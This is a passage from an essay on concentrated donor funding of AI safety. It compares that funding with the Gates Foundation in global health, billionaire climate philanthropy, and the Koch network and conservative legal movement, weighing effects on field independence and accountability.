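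There are other reasons to treat donors differently. AI safety depends more on a single funder than AI ethics does, since Humanity AI is a coalition of ten foundations. However, a coalition that plans together may offer grantees less choice than ten separate foundations. Some AI safety donors also own large stakes in AI companies, but Coefficient discloses much more than Innovation Council Action. A critic can use some of these differences to argue that AI safety's funding is worse in some respect, but not that AI safety is the only field that has to please rich donors.

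The reply doesn't answer the complaint about plutocracy, which applies to every side if donors on every side have more influence than ordinary citizens. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI employees had made 464 direct gifts to campaigns, worth about $1.2 million. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave more than 60 times that amount to Leading the Future, and even the employees were far richer than most voters. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. It describes the gifts as an effort to elect friendly candidates, which is wrong about Anthropic's restricted $40 million. But its main objection, that a tiny group of people with a financial interest in AI has far more say than everyone else, applies to Anthropic as well as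 to OpenAI's president.

Safety donors have a better defense, because Saunders-Hastings concedes that elite giving can sometimes counterbalance a stronger undemocratic influence. Eliosoff gave for this reason, and candidates who wanted AI laws had good reason to fear Leading the Future's money at the start of 2026. By November, however, safety and populist super PACs had outspent the industry's by about three to two. One of the largest backers of the safety side was an AI company, and White told Michigan Public that the contest mirrored the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. A balance between two groups of rich donors may protect some candidates from threats, but other citizens still can't afford to give on that scale.

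Saying that "everyone is funded by someone" also leaves out differences in how accountable funders are. The American Federation of Teachers, one of Guardrails Alliance's backers, raises its money from members' dues, and members elect the delegates who choose its leaders. A member who dislikes how the union spends money on AI can help vote those leaders out. Researchers who dislike Coefficient's choices and voters who dislike Andreessen's have no similar vote over those funders.

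## Comparison with the Gates Foundation in global health

The Gates Foundation has been the dominant private donor in global health for about 25 years, which makes global health a good test of whether such a donor narrows a field. The foundation gives away the fortune Bill Gates made as a co-founder of Microsoft, along with money from the investor Warren Buffett. Only the United States and Germany gave more health aid than the foundation in 2024, according to *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* (de Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton, 2025).

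Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "about 10% of a Gates Foundation" in 2025. This roughly fits the published figures, since the Gates Foundation budgeted $8.74 billion for that year and Coefficient directed a little over $1 billion. Coefficient's AI safety commitments were about 4% of the Gates budget.

### The foundation's place in global health

The Gates Foundation supplied about 10% of the 2024 revenue of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency that coordinates international health work and advises governments. WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025) records $320.9 million from the foundation, and its *Audited financial statements 2024 (A78/18)* (2025) report total revenue of $3.172 billion.

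WHO can spend core contributions fairly freely, but it must spend earmarked ones on projects the donor has agreed to. The Gates Foundation made no core contributions, and about 63% of its money went to a category that mainly funds work on polio.

| Contributor | Voluntary contributions, 2024 | Part given to core funds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $447.0 million | None |
| Gates Foundation | $320.9 million | None |
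| Gavi | $257.8 million | $0.4 million |
| United Kingdom | $239.6 million | $189.3 million |
| Germany | $161.1 million | $32.3 million |

The table leaves out the membership dues that governments also pay. Elected governments earmark their gifts too, as the American figure shows. But Britain gave almost four-fifths of its voluntary contributions without earmarks, so a large donor can support WHO and still let it set its own priorities.

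Gavi, the third-largest contributor in the table, is a partnership that helps poorer countries vaccinate children. The Gates Foundation helped create both Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and it has a seat on both boards. Its early grants to Gavi included $750 million in 1999 and another $750 million in 2005. In 2024 the foundation gave $304 million to the Global Fund's core budget, according to the Gates Foundation's *Annual report 2024*.

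The foundation also tries to influence how governments spend their aid. De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues counted at least 37 meetings between the foundation and British ministers or their most senior officials from 2020 to 2023, including eight with the prime minister. The foundation declared €4.1 million in lobbying spending in Germany in 2023. They quote the health scholar Anne-Emanuelle Birn, who credits the foundation with "an extraordinary capacity to marshal other donors to its efforts". If she is right, its influence is greater than its 10% share of WHO's revenue suggests.

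### Where the grants went

*The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation’s grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2009) was the first detailed study of the foundation's health grants. It classified 1,094 grants from January 1998 to December 2007, worth $8.95 billion. Twenty organizations received 65% of the money. International bodies such as Gavi and WHO received 40%. Of the rest, 82% went to recipients in the United States and only 5% to recipients in low- and middle-income countries. Universities in those countries received 12 of the 231 university grants.

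In a letter to The Lancet, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, scientists with large malaria grants from the foundation called it a "serious flaw" that the study ignored organizations that received money through the main recipient. If an American charity passed half of its grant to a hospital in Tanzania, the study would count the whole grant as American. The 5% figure therefore understates how much money reached poorer countries. It is a better guide to who controlled the money, because the American charity would normally choose the hospital and agree on the terms with it.

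More than a third of the money paid for research, mostly on vaccines and microbicides (products that block sexually transmitted infections). In an editorial published with the study, The Lancet asked the foundation to match its grants more closely to the diseases that cause the most suffering and to invest more in poorer countries' health systems. The foundation had declined the journal's invitation to respond to the study.

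A study published in October 2025 found a similar pattern in the foundation's grants to WHO. According to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization’s priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*, the foundation made 640 grants worth $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024. Almost 60% of the money was for polio. Health systems received 0.7%, and water and sanitation 0.2%. Noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, cause 74% of deaths worldwide but received less than 1% of the money.

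These percentages don't show that the foundation chose badly. A dollar spent on a cheap vaccine for children may save more years of life than a dollar spent on heart disease. The foundation may also have funded other work elsewhere, since WHO received only 6.4% of its grant money. Its spending on polio is harder to defend by the number of people affected, since malaria and HIV do far more harm. The foundation would say that eradicating a disease permanently ends the cost of fighting it, which could justify spending heavily on the last few cases.

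### Whether vaccines displaced other work

Birn and the sociologist Linsey McGoey criticize the foundation's priorities more broadly. *The Gates Foundation’s grants to the World Health Organization, 1998-2022* quotes Birn as saying that the foundation has a "narrowly conceived understanding of health as the product of technical interventions". The foundation spends much more on vaccines and devices than on clinics, nurses, clean water and reducing the poverty that makes people sick. McGoey's book *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* (2015) adds an economic argument. O'Connor quotes a reviewer of the book who says this kind of philanthropy leaves unequal power in place and deepens poorer countries' dependence on the United States and Europe.

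This criticism resembles the complaint that AI safety donors prefer technical fixes, and it has the same gap, because funding one thing heavily does not necessarily take money from another. Suppose a field spends $10 million on each of ten diseases, and a new donor adds $200 million for one of them. That disease's share of funding rises from 10% to 70%, but the other nine still receive $10 million each.

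Work on other health problems suffers if the new money attracts its scientists or takes up officials' time. O'Connor thinks this happened at WHO. He says malaria donations saved lives but also drew the agency's tax-funded attention away from equally important problems, though he doesn't measure how much attention moved. The 2025 study makes a narrower claim, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*. It sees no problem if other donors pay for what the foundation leaves out, but if nobody does, the subject becomes a "pocket of poverty" in WHO's budget.

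They hold WHO's member states mainly responsible. Dues provided 75% of WHO's revenue in the early 1970s, but donors' voluntary gifts now provide about 90%. For decades, governments chose not to pay the extra money that could have kept WHO independent.

### Kochi's complaint about malaria research

In the late 1990s, the world spent $84 million a year on malaria research. The Gates Foundation helped roughly triple that sum, according to McCoy and colleagues. If the foundation supplied the whole increase, it was providing about two-thirds of all malaria research spending.

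Arata Kochi, the head of WHO's malaria program, criticized this dominance in a memo to WHO's director general that became public in February 2008. He accepted that the foundation's money was crucial but warned that it could stifle disagreement among scientists and end WHO's role in making policy. *Gates Foundation’s Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) quotes his claim that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked. Kochi argued that they had an interest in protecting one another's work, which made independent reviews hard to get. The foundation rejected the charge, according to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*.

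Kochi was defending his own agency's authority, and one official's memo can't establish that reviews were biased. But grant totals would not show the kind of narrowing he describes, because a field's funding can triple while fewer people in it are free to say that an idea is wrong.

The foundation's goals also affected which malaria research scientists did. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes the foundation's new emphasis on a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease. People who received it could still catch malaria but wouldn't pass it on, so someone who mainly wanted to protect individual children would look for a different vaccine.

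### What the foundation's defenders can show

The foundation's defenders can cite measurable results. Gavi has helped immunize more than 1.1 billion children since 2000, according to its *Lower-Income Countries Commit Record U.S.$ 250 Million Towards Immunisation*. WHO told CIDRAP that its work with the foundation had saved millions of lives.

Researchers estimate how many deaths a program averted by comparing actual deaths with the number they would expect without the program. If a disease kills 10 in every 1,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine prevents 80% of those deaths, vaccinating a million children saves about 8,000 lives. The estimate depends on both rates, which researchers can check. Dividing the credit is harder, since governments and other donors also paid for the programs the Gates Foundation funded, and some of those programs would have gone ahead without it.

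The case is stronger for diseases that other funders neglected. Most people who die of malaria and tuberculosis are too poor to be profitable customers, so drug companies have little reason to develop new products for them. The foundation gave one nonprofit $137 million in 2005 to find new malaria drugs, and gave another nonprofit $201 million in 2007 to develop a better tuberculosis vaccine.

*Navigating uncertainties of death*, an interview study, covers a more recent project that used small tissue samples to find out why people died. Some interviewees praised the foundation for investing in a field that others may not have funded. Others would have preferred less glamorous spending on health systems, and one said the foundation had "much deeper pockets than everybody else put together".

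The foundation became more important after the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025. The American withdrawal from WHO, which took effect in January 2026, left the foundation as the agency's largest single funder, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. WHO expected to lose 22% of its staff between January 2025 and June 2026. The United States also refused to fund Gavi in 2026, though it pledged money to the Global Fund (Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws*, 2026). In a recent round of polio pledges totaling $1.9 billion, the foundation promised $1.2 billion and the United States $46 million (Health Policy Watch's *Global leaders pledge $1.9 billion to polio eradication*).

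A new president could not cancel the Gates Foundation's grants, which supports the argument for having several independent funders. But private money also has limits. The foundation planned to spend $9 billion in 2026 and still could not stop WHO from cutting programs for tuberculosis and maternal care.

Gates plans to give the foundation most of his remaining fortune and close it by 2045, according to Devex's *Money Matters*. This answers Reich's objection to foundations that last forever, and it gives governments almost 20 years to prepare. They made a start in 2022, when WHO's members agreed to raise dues from 16% of the core budget to 50% by 2030–31. If they keep to this, WHO will depend less on every donor well before the foundation closes.

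### How far the comparison applies to AI safety

Coefficient is much smaller than the Gates Foundation but provides a larger share of its field's funding. It committed more to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 than governments did, whereas the Gates Foundation supplies a tenth of WHO's revenue. Malaria research in 2008 and polio eradication are closer comparisons. The foundation provided 56.5% of WHO's money for polio eradication in 2022 and 2023. Kochi's warning about malaria research therefore applies to AI safety more directly than complaints about the foundation's share of WHO's whole budget do.

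WHO has a mandate from its member states to set health policy, and Kochi could appeal to that mandate when he thought a donor was taking over. AI safety has national institutes but no international body with comparable authority or membership. WHO's history also suggests that a mandate is not enough. If a new AI agency relied on earmarked gifts, its budget would follow the donors' interests, so governments would need to give it dependable money from the start. Donors who wanted to help could follow Britain's example and contribute to the agency's core budget.

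AI safety donors cannot defend their grants by pointing to lives saved, as the Gates Foundation can. Researchers can check estimates of a vaccine's benefits against death rates, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented. AI safety donors can point to people trained, dangerous AI behavior found and methods that companies adopted, but these are closer to counts of vaccine doses than of lives saved. Independent criticism is therefore more important in AI safety, since a donor backing the wrong approach might not find out for years.

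Financial conflicts are also more direct in AI safety, where some donors own large stakes in the companies their grantees test. The closest parallel in health would be a foundation that owned a drug company and paid outsiders to test its drugs. Gates made his fortune in software, and a malaria vaccine does little to increase its value. Critics have still objected to some of his foundation's investments, including four health groups that accused it in a report of investing in unethical corporations (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Questions Raised About Gates Foundation’s Health Grants* (2008)).

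Most people affected by the Gates Foundation's decisions live far from its Seattle headquarters and have little say in them. Many who could speak for them receive its money. Undark (2025) notes that the foundation has funded newsrooms including NPR, Der Spiegel and Al Jazeera, as well as MIT, whose journalism program publishes Undark. AI safety donors also fund journalists and universities, and Cremer's account shows that some researchers feared offending them. But these donors face much more vocal opposition than the Gates Foundation does, from the White House and much of the AI industry.

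That opposition is mostly American, although AI could harm people everywhere. If Malawi's government dislikes how earmarked gifts shape WHO's work, it can object at the agency's annual assembly and vote for higher dues. It has no comparable vote on Coefficient's grants, or on the AI models those grants are meant to make safe.

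## Comparison with billionaire giving on climate change

Rich donors have funded climate work on a large scale since the early 1990s, and their record only partly supports the charge that they prefer technical fixes to political change. The largest climate donors have favored market-based remedies, but they have also spent heavily on politics, and for years they gave almost nothing to some of the technologies that energy experts recommended.

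### The "Design to Win" strategy

The political scientist Edouard Morena thinks elite donors steered climate policy toward markets and innovation. *Do Philanthropists Actually Love the Planet?* (Morena 2018) argues that the big climate foundations present themselves as neutral problem-solvers but share a belief that "the market knows best". Morena accepts that they sincerely want to solve the climate crisis, but says they also want to keep the economic order that many people blame for it. The foundations expected investors and businesses, not governments, to lead the change, so they funded policies that would make green investment attractive.

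*Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) gives the history of "Design to Win", a strategy that the Hewlett Foundation and several other funders commissioned from a consulting firm. The consultants' 2007 report urged donors to raise their climate and energy giving from $210 million a year to more than $600 million. In 2008 the sponsors set up ClimateWorks, a foundation that collects money from other foundations and passes it on to grantees. Over the next few years, donors who followed the strategy gave more than $368 million, largely to promote renewable energy, close coal plants and put a price on carbon emissions. Just 25 groups received over half of the money, and almost all were professional national organizations that negotiated with politicians and companies.

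The donors' main goal in Washington was a cap-and-trade law, which would have capped total US emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Trading permits is a market remedy, but the cap would have been one of the largest regulations in American history. The strategy therefore supports Morena's claim that the donors wanted to work within capitalism, but it does not support the simpler claim that they avoided politics.

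The bill passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate the next year. Gunther (2018), in *The failure of climate philanthropy*, blames donors for failing to build popular support. He notes that since 2008, foundations that wanted experts to choose the grants had given $1.3 billion to ClimateWorks and $940 million to the Energy Foundation, which also redistributes other foundations' money.

This arrangement saved grantees from pitching to several funders, but it also gave a single staff great influence over them. According to Nisbet, critics accused the Energy Foundation of sidelining activist and consumer groups and of warning grantees who questioned its policy goals that they could lose their funding. Other scholars examined its grants and those of its allies in 2007 and found that the money went to local activists as well as national centrist groups, so the critics probably exaggerated.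 Coefficient could face the same problem as it takes on more donors.

### What 19 foundations paid for

Nisbet also compiled 2,502 grants, worth $556.7 million in total, that 19 foundations made for climate and energy work in the United States between 2011 and 2015. He sorted them by main purpose.

| Purpose | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and mobilization | $151.5 million | 27% |
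| Renewable energy and efficiency | $140.3 million | 25% |
| Climate policy and adaptation | $91.4 million | 16% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | $72.6 million | 13% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | $69.4 million | 12% |
| Public transport and clean vehicles | $21.0 million | 4% |
| Other low-carbon technologies | $10.5 million | 2% |

The foundations spent more on shaping opinion and fighting fossil fuels than on renewable energy and efficiency. Even the renewables money went mostly toward promoting clean energy rather than inventing it. Most of the money in the last row went toward making natural gas cleaner and safer. Carbon capture, which traps emissions before they leave a power plant or factory, got $1.3 million. Nuclear power got nothing, though one foundation gave $175,000 to groups opposing it. Donors who simply liked technology would probably have spent more on carbon capture and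 nuclear power.

Nisbet thinks the foundations should have funded nuclear power and carbon capture, because several expert plans for cutting emissions rely on them. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* points out that the foundation that paid for his research had given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, which favors nuclear power. That is a reason for some caution about his advice, but not about his totals, which anyone can check against public records. A bigger limitation is that he chose several of the 19 foundations for their unusual focus, such as opposing fracking, so the shares of funding he reports don't represent all climate giving.

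The figures are also consistent with part of Morena's criticism. Only about $43 million of the communication money, or 8% of all the grants, paid directly for organizing and activism, and large national groups received much of that. For example, the MacArthur Foundation gave the Nature Conservancy $10 million to mobilize voters. Another 7% of the total went to climate justice or to helping low-income households get clean energy. None of the main categories covers public ownership of energy companies. Professionals ran most of the political work the donors funded, and little of it challenged who owns the energy industry.

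More recent figures show a similar mix on a much larger scale. *Funding trends 2024*, an annual survey by ClimateWorks (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024), tracked $16.4 billion that foundations worldwide gave to reduce climate change between 2019 and 2023. Clean electricity received the most of any sector, at $1.83 billion. Efforts to challenge fossil fuels received $895 million and removing carbon dioxide from the air $830 million, so donors had become more willing to fund new technology. But in the United States they spent about $205 million a year on public engagement, such as grassroots campaigns, and only $135 million on clean electricity.

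Foundations' climate giving had reached $6 billion a year by 2024, including $840 million for clean electricity, according to *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026). *Funding trends 2026* (ClimateWorks, 2026) puts the total at $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion, including gifts from individuals. The detailed breakdown covers only foundation giving, which is between a third and a half of the total, and billionaires who give without a foundation could have quite different preferences.

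### Whether living technology billionaires are different

Morena distinguishes older foundations such as Ford and Rockefeller, built on industrial fortunes, from newer ones whose founders made their money in technology and finance. In the 1980s the older foundations paid for climate research and helped establish the United Nations bodies that still assess the science and host the negotiations. The newer foundations brought in business methods and supervised grantees more closely.

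But the preference for markets and engineering predates most of the newcomers. The Rockefeller, Pew and MacArthur foundations funded the launch of the Energy Foundation in 1991, and Nisbet credits it with turning the discussion toward "market-driven engineering solutions" in the 1990s. The Hewlett and Packard foundations, which backed "Design to Win", come from a technology fortune, but both founders of the computer company Hewlett-Packard had died by 2001, so living donors' habits can't explain that strategy.

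Nisbet's data also include the foundations of three living billionaires: Michael Bloomberg, who sells financial data, Eric Schmidt of Google and Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay. Together they gave $78 million. At least two-thirds of it went to opposing fossil fuels or to media, communication and organizing. Bloomberg's foundation gave the Sierra Club $20 million to fight coal power. These three donors, at least, were more political than the older foundations.

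Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, pledged $10 billion for climate and nature in 2020, to be spent by 2030. *Jeff Bezos pledged $10 billion for climate change* (Lake, 2026) reports that his Bezos Earth Fund had paid out only about $2.3 billion by April 2026. The fund has set aside up to $100 million for projects that use AI and granted $3.5 million for nuclear energy, but its largest commitments are in other areas. Devex reports initial commitments of $2 billion for conserving nature and $1 billion for food.

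The Bezos Earth Fund has also supported groups that technology donors are said to neglect. Its first round of grants included $151 million for environmental justice, 19% of the total, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Bezos Earth Fund’s Latest Grants Favor Environmental Justice Veterans*. Some of those groups received more from Bezos than they had raised in their entire history.

The fund's support for the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' plans to cut emissions, raises a different concern, because Bezos was paying an organization that judged corporate climate targets while he owned a large stake in Amazon. The funding has since ended, and accounts of why differ. Energy Connects' *Bezos Earth Fund Cuts Ties With Climate Standards Group, FT Says* (2025) mentions complaints by the initiative's staff about the fund's influence. ESG Post's *Bezos Earth Fund ends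 funding for Science Based Targets Initiative* says a three-year, $18 million agreement ran out and the initiative did not ask for more. The second account is enough to explain why the funding ended, but it doesn't address the staff's complaints.

The charge applies better to Bill Gates, who founded Breakthrough Energy in 2015 to support clean energy. For years it invested in new companies and engaged in political advocacy. In March 2025 it dismissed its US policy team, its European unit and most of the staff who worked with other climate groups, but kept the parts that built companies. Gelles (2025) reports that Gates did not expect the policy team to achieve much while Republicans controlled Washington.

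Gates based this decision on what he thought would work, so it doesn't show that he disliked politics. Other donors reached the opposite judgment. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give away their money, put innovation policy and conservative climate groups among its priorities for 2025 because it thought existing climate laws were in danger (*Climate Fund Impact Report*, 2025). Gates's decision shows how much a field can depend on one living donor, who can close a policy program on two continents because of an unfavorable election result.

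Breakthrough has since cut back on technology as well. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Breakthrough's Catalyst fund, which had raised more than $1 billion to build first-of-a-kind projects, had stopped making new investments after backing ten startups. A month earlier, having already dismissed the American staff whose job was to persuade governments, Gates had written that the market could not solve climate change alone and that governments needed to do more.

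In his October 2025 memo *Three tough truths about climate*, Gates wrote that climate change would not end civilization, that innovation could bring emissions down, and that donors should judge climate spending by how much it improves poor people's lives. His main measure of progress is the "Green Premium", the extra cost of doing something cleanly. For example, few builders will voluntarily choose clean steel that costs 20% more than ordinary steel, but they have little reason to avoid it once the prices are equal.

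Gates's memo set off what Worland (2025) called a "firestorm". It is the clearest statement of faith in technology by any large climate donor, though he also asks for government policies and more spending on health and farming. He has a financial interest in the argument because he founded one of the companies he names as promising, the nuclear company TerraPower.

Reflecting sunlight would be the purest technical fix for climate change, because particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet without anyone burning less coal. None of the grants in Nisbet's study paid for research on it, but Harvard University's program on the subject later drew money from both old foundations and living billionaires, including Gates, the Hewlett and Sloan foundations, and Open Philanthropy. The researchers had funding for a planned balloon flight over Sweden in 2021 to test their equipment, but they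 called it off after the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and environmental groups objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

### Cheap solar power and AI safety research

Defenders of technical fixes can point to solar power. Decades of climate talks failed to produce binding limits strict enough to stop warming, while solar panels became so cheap that people now buy them to save money. Gates writes that over about ten years, the International Energy Agency cut its forecast of carbon dioxide emissions in 2040 from 50 billion tons to 30 billion. He attributes much of the drop to cheaper solar, wind, batteries and electric cars. Menon and Dooley also describe renewables as generally the cheapest form of energy.

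The success of solar power is a strong reply to the view that technical fixes are only a way of avoiding real change, but it is a weaker defense of private donors, because governments were mainly responsible for it. German subsidies created a large market for solar panels, and Chinese factories, with state support, brought down the price. American donors helped by campaigning for laws that required utilities to buy renewable power. The Energy Foundation says it helped pass such laws in dozens of states. So the best example of a successful technical fix also depended on politics. A lower forecast also doesn't mean that emissions have fallen, and Gates still expects warming of 2 to 3 degrees Celsius by 2100.

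AI safety donors can't easily copy this success. Solar panels shrink the industry that does the damage by taking customers from coal plants, but much technical safety research improves the product that people are worried about. For example, training models on human ratings made them better behaved and also much easier to sell. Safety research that only appears to work may lead companies to release dangerous models sooner, because buyers and officials feel reassured.

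Carbon capture is a closer comparison, because it could let a coal plant keep running with less harm. The foundations in Nisbet's study gave carbon capture 0.2% of their money, while technical research took 45% of Coefficient's AI safety commitments in 2025. AI safety donors are therefore putting much of their money into a kind of remedy that climate donors mostly avoided at the time. They have good reason to, since nobody has a replacement for AI that offers the same benefits without the danger. Some of their research could also slow the industry, such as tests that show a model is too dangerous to release.

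Gates's Green Premium suggests which safety research would need political help. If a safety method costs nothing and makes a model more reliable, companies will adopt it without a law. If it makes the model a third slower, a company that adopts it alone will lose customers to its rivals. Donors who fund such a method would also have to reduce the slowdown or support a law requiring every company to use it.

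## Comparison with the Koch network and the conservative legal movement

In the 1970s, conservative donors in the United States began paying to change how judges, professors and politicians thought about government. Their record is some of the best evidence that private donors can build institutions that change policy. But the work took decades, several projects failed, and the donors depended on Republican presidents to appoint judges who shared their ideas.

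### How donors built a legal movement

The political scientist Steven Teles tells the movement's history in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. Conservatives found that winning elections did little to reverse liberal court rulings, because liberals dominated law schools and legal charities. The Ford Foundation had helped build that dominance by funding liberal public interest law firms. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, thinks Teles's most important finding is that changing the law takes a supply of trained advocates, law firms and judges, as well as voters who want the change. Conservative donors set out to fund that supply. They had no master plan, and the organizers Teles describes learned by trial and error.

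In 1982 conservative law students at Yale and the University of Chicago started the Federalist Society, with early support from the John M. Olin Foundation, which was giving away a fortune made in chemicals and munitions. The society holds debates, often with liberal speakers, and takes no official positions. Its members meet through it and later help one another find jobs. It also started a fellowship to help young conservatives become law professors. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, recalls that two people had separately suggested the fellowship to the society's director, Eugene Meyer.

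AI safety donors have paid for student clubs similar to the Federalist Society's and for training programs such as MATS. Federalist Society members can earn a living at ordinary law firms or in the courts, but many MATS graduates work for AI companies or for groups that need grants. AI safety donors therefore have to keep paying for many of the people they train.

Conservative donors supported law and economics, which judges legal rules by their costs and benefits, at universities in two ways. In a Crooked Timber seminar on Teles's book (2009), Henry Farrell writes that Olin paid for programs at many law schools, including Berkeley's, which was not conservative. Henry Manne, a law professor, built up George Mason's law school as an openly libertarian institution. Olin's approach brought more prestige but less control. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, moderate liberals increasingly dominated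 the field as it became mainstream, and it became too mathematical to interest many lawyers. George Mason stayed closer to its donors' outlook, but some of its gift agreements later caused a scandal.

AI safety donors have mostly followed Olin's approach by funding centers at Berkeley, Oxford and Georgetown. Some of these centers will probably drift away from their donors' views. That could suit a donor who wants to find out how dangerous AI is, but not one who wants support for a particular law.

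Conservative donors also paid for lawsuits. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Teles covers two generations of conservative public interest law firms. The early ones relied on local businesses, which often preferred a deal with regulators to a fight over principle. Later groups, such as the Institute for Justice, chose their own causes and sympathetic clients. The institute lost its best-known case in 2005, when the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take a woman's house for private development, but many states then restricted such takings. AI safety donors seem to have built much less capacity for lawsuits, partly because there are still few AI safety laws to enforce in court.

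The Federalist Society's founders soon got jobs in the Reagan administration, but the conservative legal movement took much longer to change the Supreme Court. In 1992, ten years after the society's first conference, five justices appointed by Republicans upheld the right to abortion. Anyone judging the movement then could have called it a failure. Thirty years later, a Court with three justices appointed by Donald Trump ended that right. Leonard Leo, a longtime leader of the society, had advised Trump on whom to appoint. The movement had candidates ready, but its success also depended on Trump winning an election and having three seats to fill.

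### Henry Manne's course for judges

In 1976 Manne started an economics course for federal judges. He had already run summer seminars for law professors at the University of Rochester, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014). Judges spent two weeks at a beachside hotel, all expenses paid, and could bring their families. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Conservative foundations and large companies supplied much of the money. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including many appointed by Democrats. Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked the organizers for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses".

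*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) measured how the course affected judges' decisions, using about 200,000 appeals court cases and a million criminal sentences from lower courts. The researchers compared judges who attended in different years, because the decisions of judges who never attended already differed and were changing at a different rate. Until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had attended did not get unusual cases.

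Suppose two judges sit on the same court, and one takes the course in 1980 and the other in 1986. The first votes against regulators in 35% of cases before 1980 and 55% just after. Over the same years, the second judge's rate rises from 35% to 38%. The estimated effect of the course is 17 percentage points, which is the first judge's 20-point rise minus the 3 points that would probably have happened anyway.

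| Decision | Change after the course | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Use of economic language in appeals court opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations | The effect fades in the long run |
| Votes against labor and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Some judges' votes may have been shifting already |
| Conservative votes in labor and regulation cases | Up 5 to 30 percentage points | Small sample, and the estimate depends on the method |
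| Sending a convicted defendant to prison | Up about 6 percentage points | An earlier trend could explain part of it |
| Votes in antitrust cases | No clear change | Only about 100 cases |

This is some of the strongest evidence that donor-funded teaching can change public decisions, because few other studies have such a good comparison group. But it is not a randomized experiment, and the result on regulatory agencies disappears when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases.

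Ash and colleagues also estimate how much the course increased conservative voting across the courts as a whole. They multiply their lowest estimate of the increase among judges who attended, 5 percentage points, by the 40% of judges who did so, which gives 2 points. Conservative voting in the appeals courts rose by about 20 points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, so the course could account for a tenth of the rise. That is a large effect for a two-week course, but most of the rise had other causes.

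The effects differed somewhat from what donors had paid for. Manne raised $10,000 from each of 11 large corporations with a pitch that focused on antitrust law, where the study found no clear effect. The study estimated that the course led judges to send more people to prison, although it did not emphasize criminal law. The increase was larger for crimes other than drug offenses, possibly because Friedman and other lecturers wanted to legalize drugs.

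Manne could get these results without teaching anything false. The course stayed within mainstream economics, and its lecturers included liberals. But George Priest, who often taught in it, recalled that the liberals were given safe subjects, and that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". An AI safety donor could similarly pay for an accurate course on how people might lose control of AI, and officials who took it might then spend less time on wages or surveillance.

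*What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, a review of Teles's book, ranks academic law and economics as the least important part of the movement, behind the law firms and the Federalist Society. The later study of judges suggests that economics mattered more once people with power had studied it. AI safety programs mostly train people who don't have power yet. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), for example, describes a three-month program in which people from various professions did supervised research projects.

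The study can't show whether the judges' new rulings were better or worse. Manne's course will look like a success to readers who think agencies regulate too much, but not to those who think they regulate too little. The Ford Foundation had used similar methods for liberal causes, and a donor with mistaken ideas about AI could use them too.

### The Koch network

Charles and David Koch, whose company refines oil and makes chemicals, built a similar set of institutions for elected politics. Charles Koch helped found the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in 1977. In 2003 the brothers began holding regular seminars where other rich conservatives pledged money. In 2004 they launched Americans for Prosperity, which lobbies and campaigns across the country.

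Theda Skocpol and Alexander Hertel-Fernandez describe the Koch network as "cadre-led" in *The Koch Effect* (2016). Professional staff coordinate its donors, think tanks, lobbyists and local organizers from the center. In *The Koch Network and Republican Party Extremism*, Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez argue that this coordination helped pull the Republican Party to the right. *New Koch* (Harvard University, 2016) quotes a description of the network as one that "operates on the scale of a national U.S. political party".

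*When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces* (Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar, 2022) compares the Koch network with the Democracy Alliance, a club that rich progressives formed in 2005. The Koch donors funded a tightly run political organization, while the Democracy Alliance spread its members' money over dozens of separate groups. AI safety has features of both. Coefficient's staff recruit founders and design new organizations, but its grantees are legally independent and sometimes campaign for opposite policies.

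The network has also placed many people in government and politics. Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez agreed in an interview with Farrell that former Koch staff worked throughout the 2016 Republican campaigns. One of them, Corey Lewandowski, was running Trump's. But the Kochs declined to back Trump, who won and imposed tariffs they opposed. Lewandowski's career shows that donors can't count on former employees to keep working for their goals. The network's long campaign to repeal Barack Obama's health care law also failed in the Senate in 2017.

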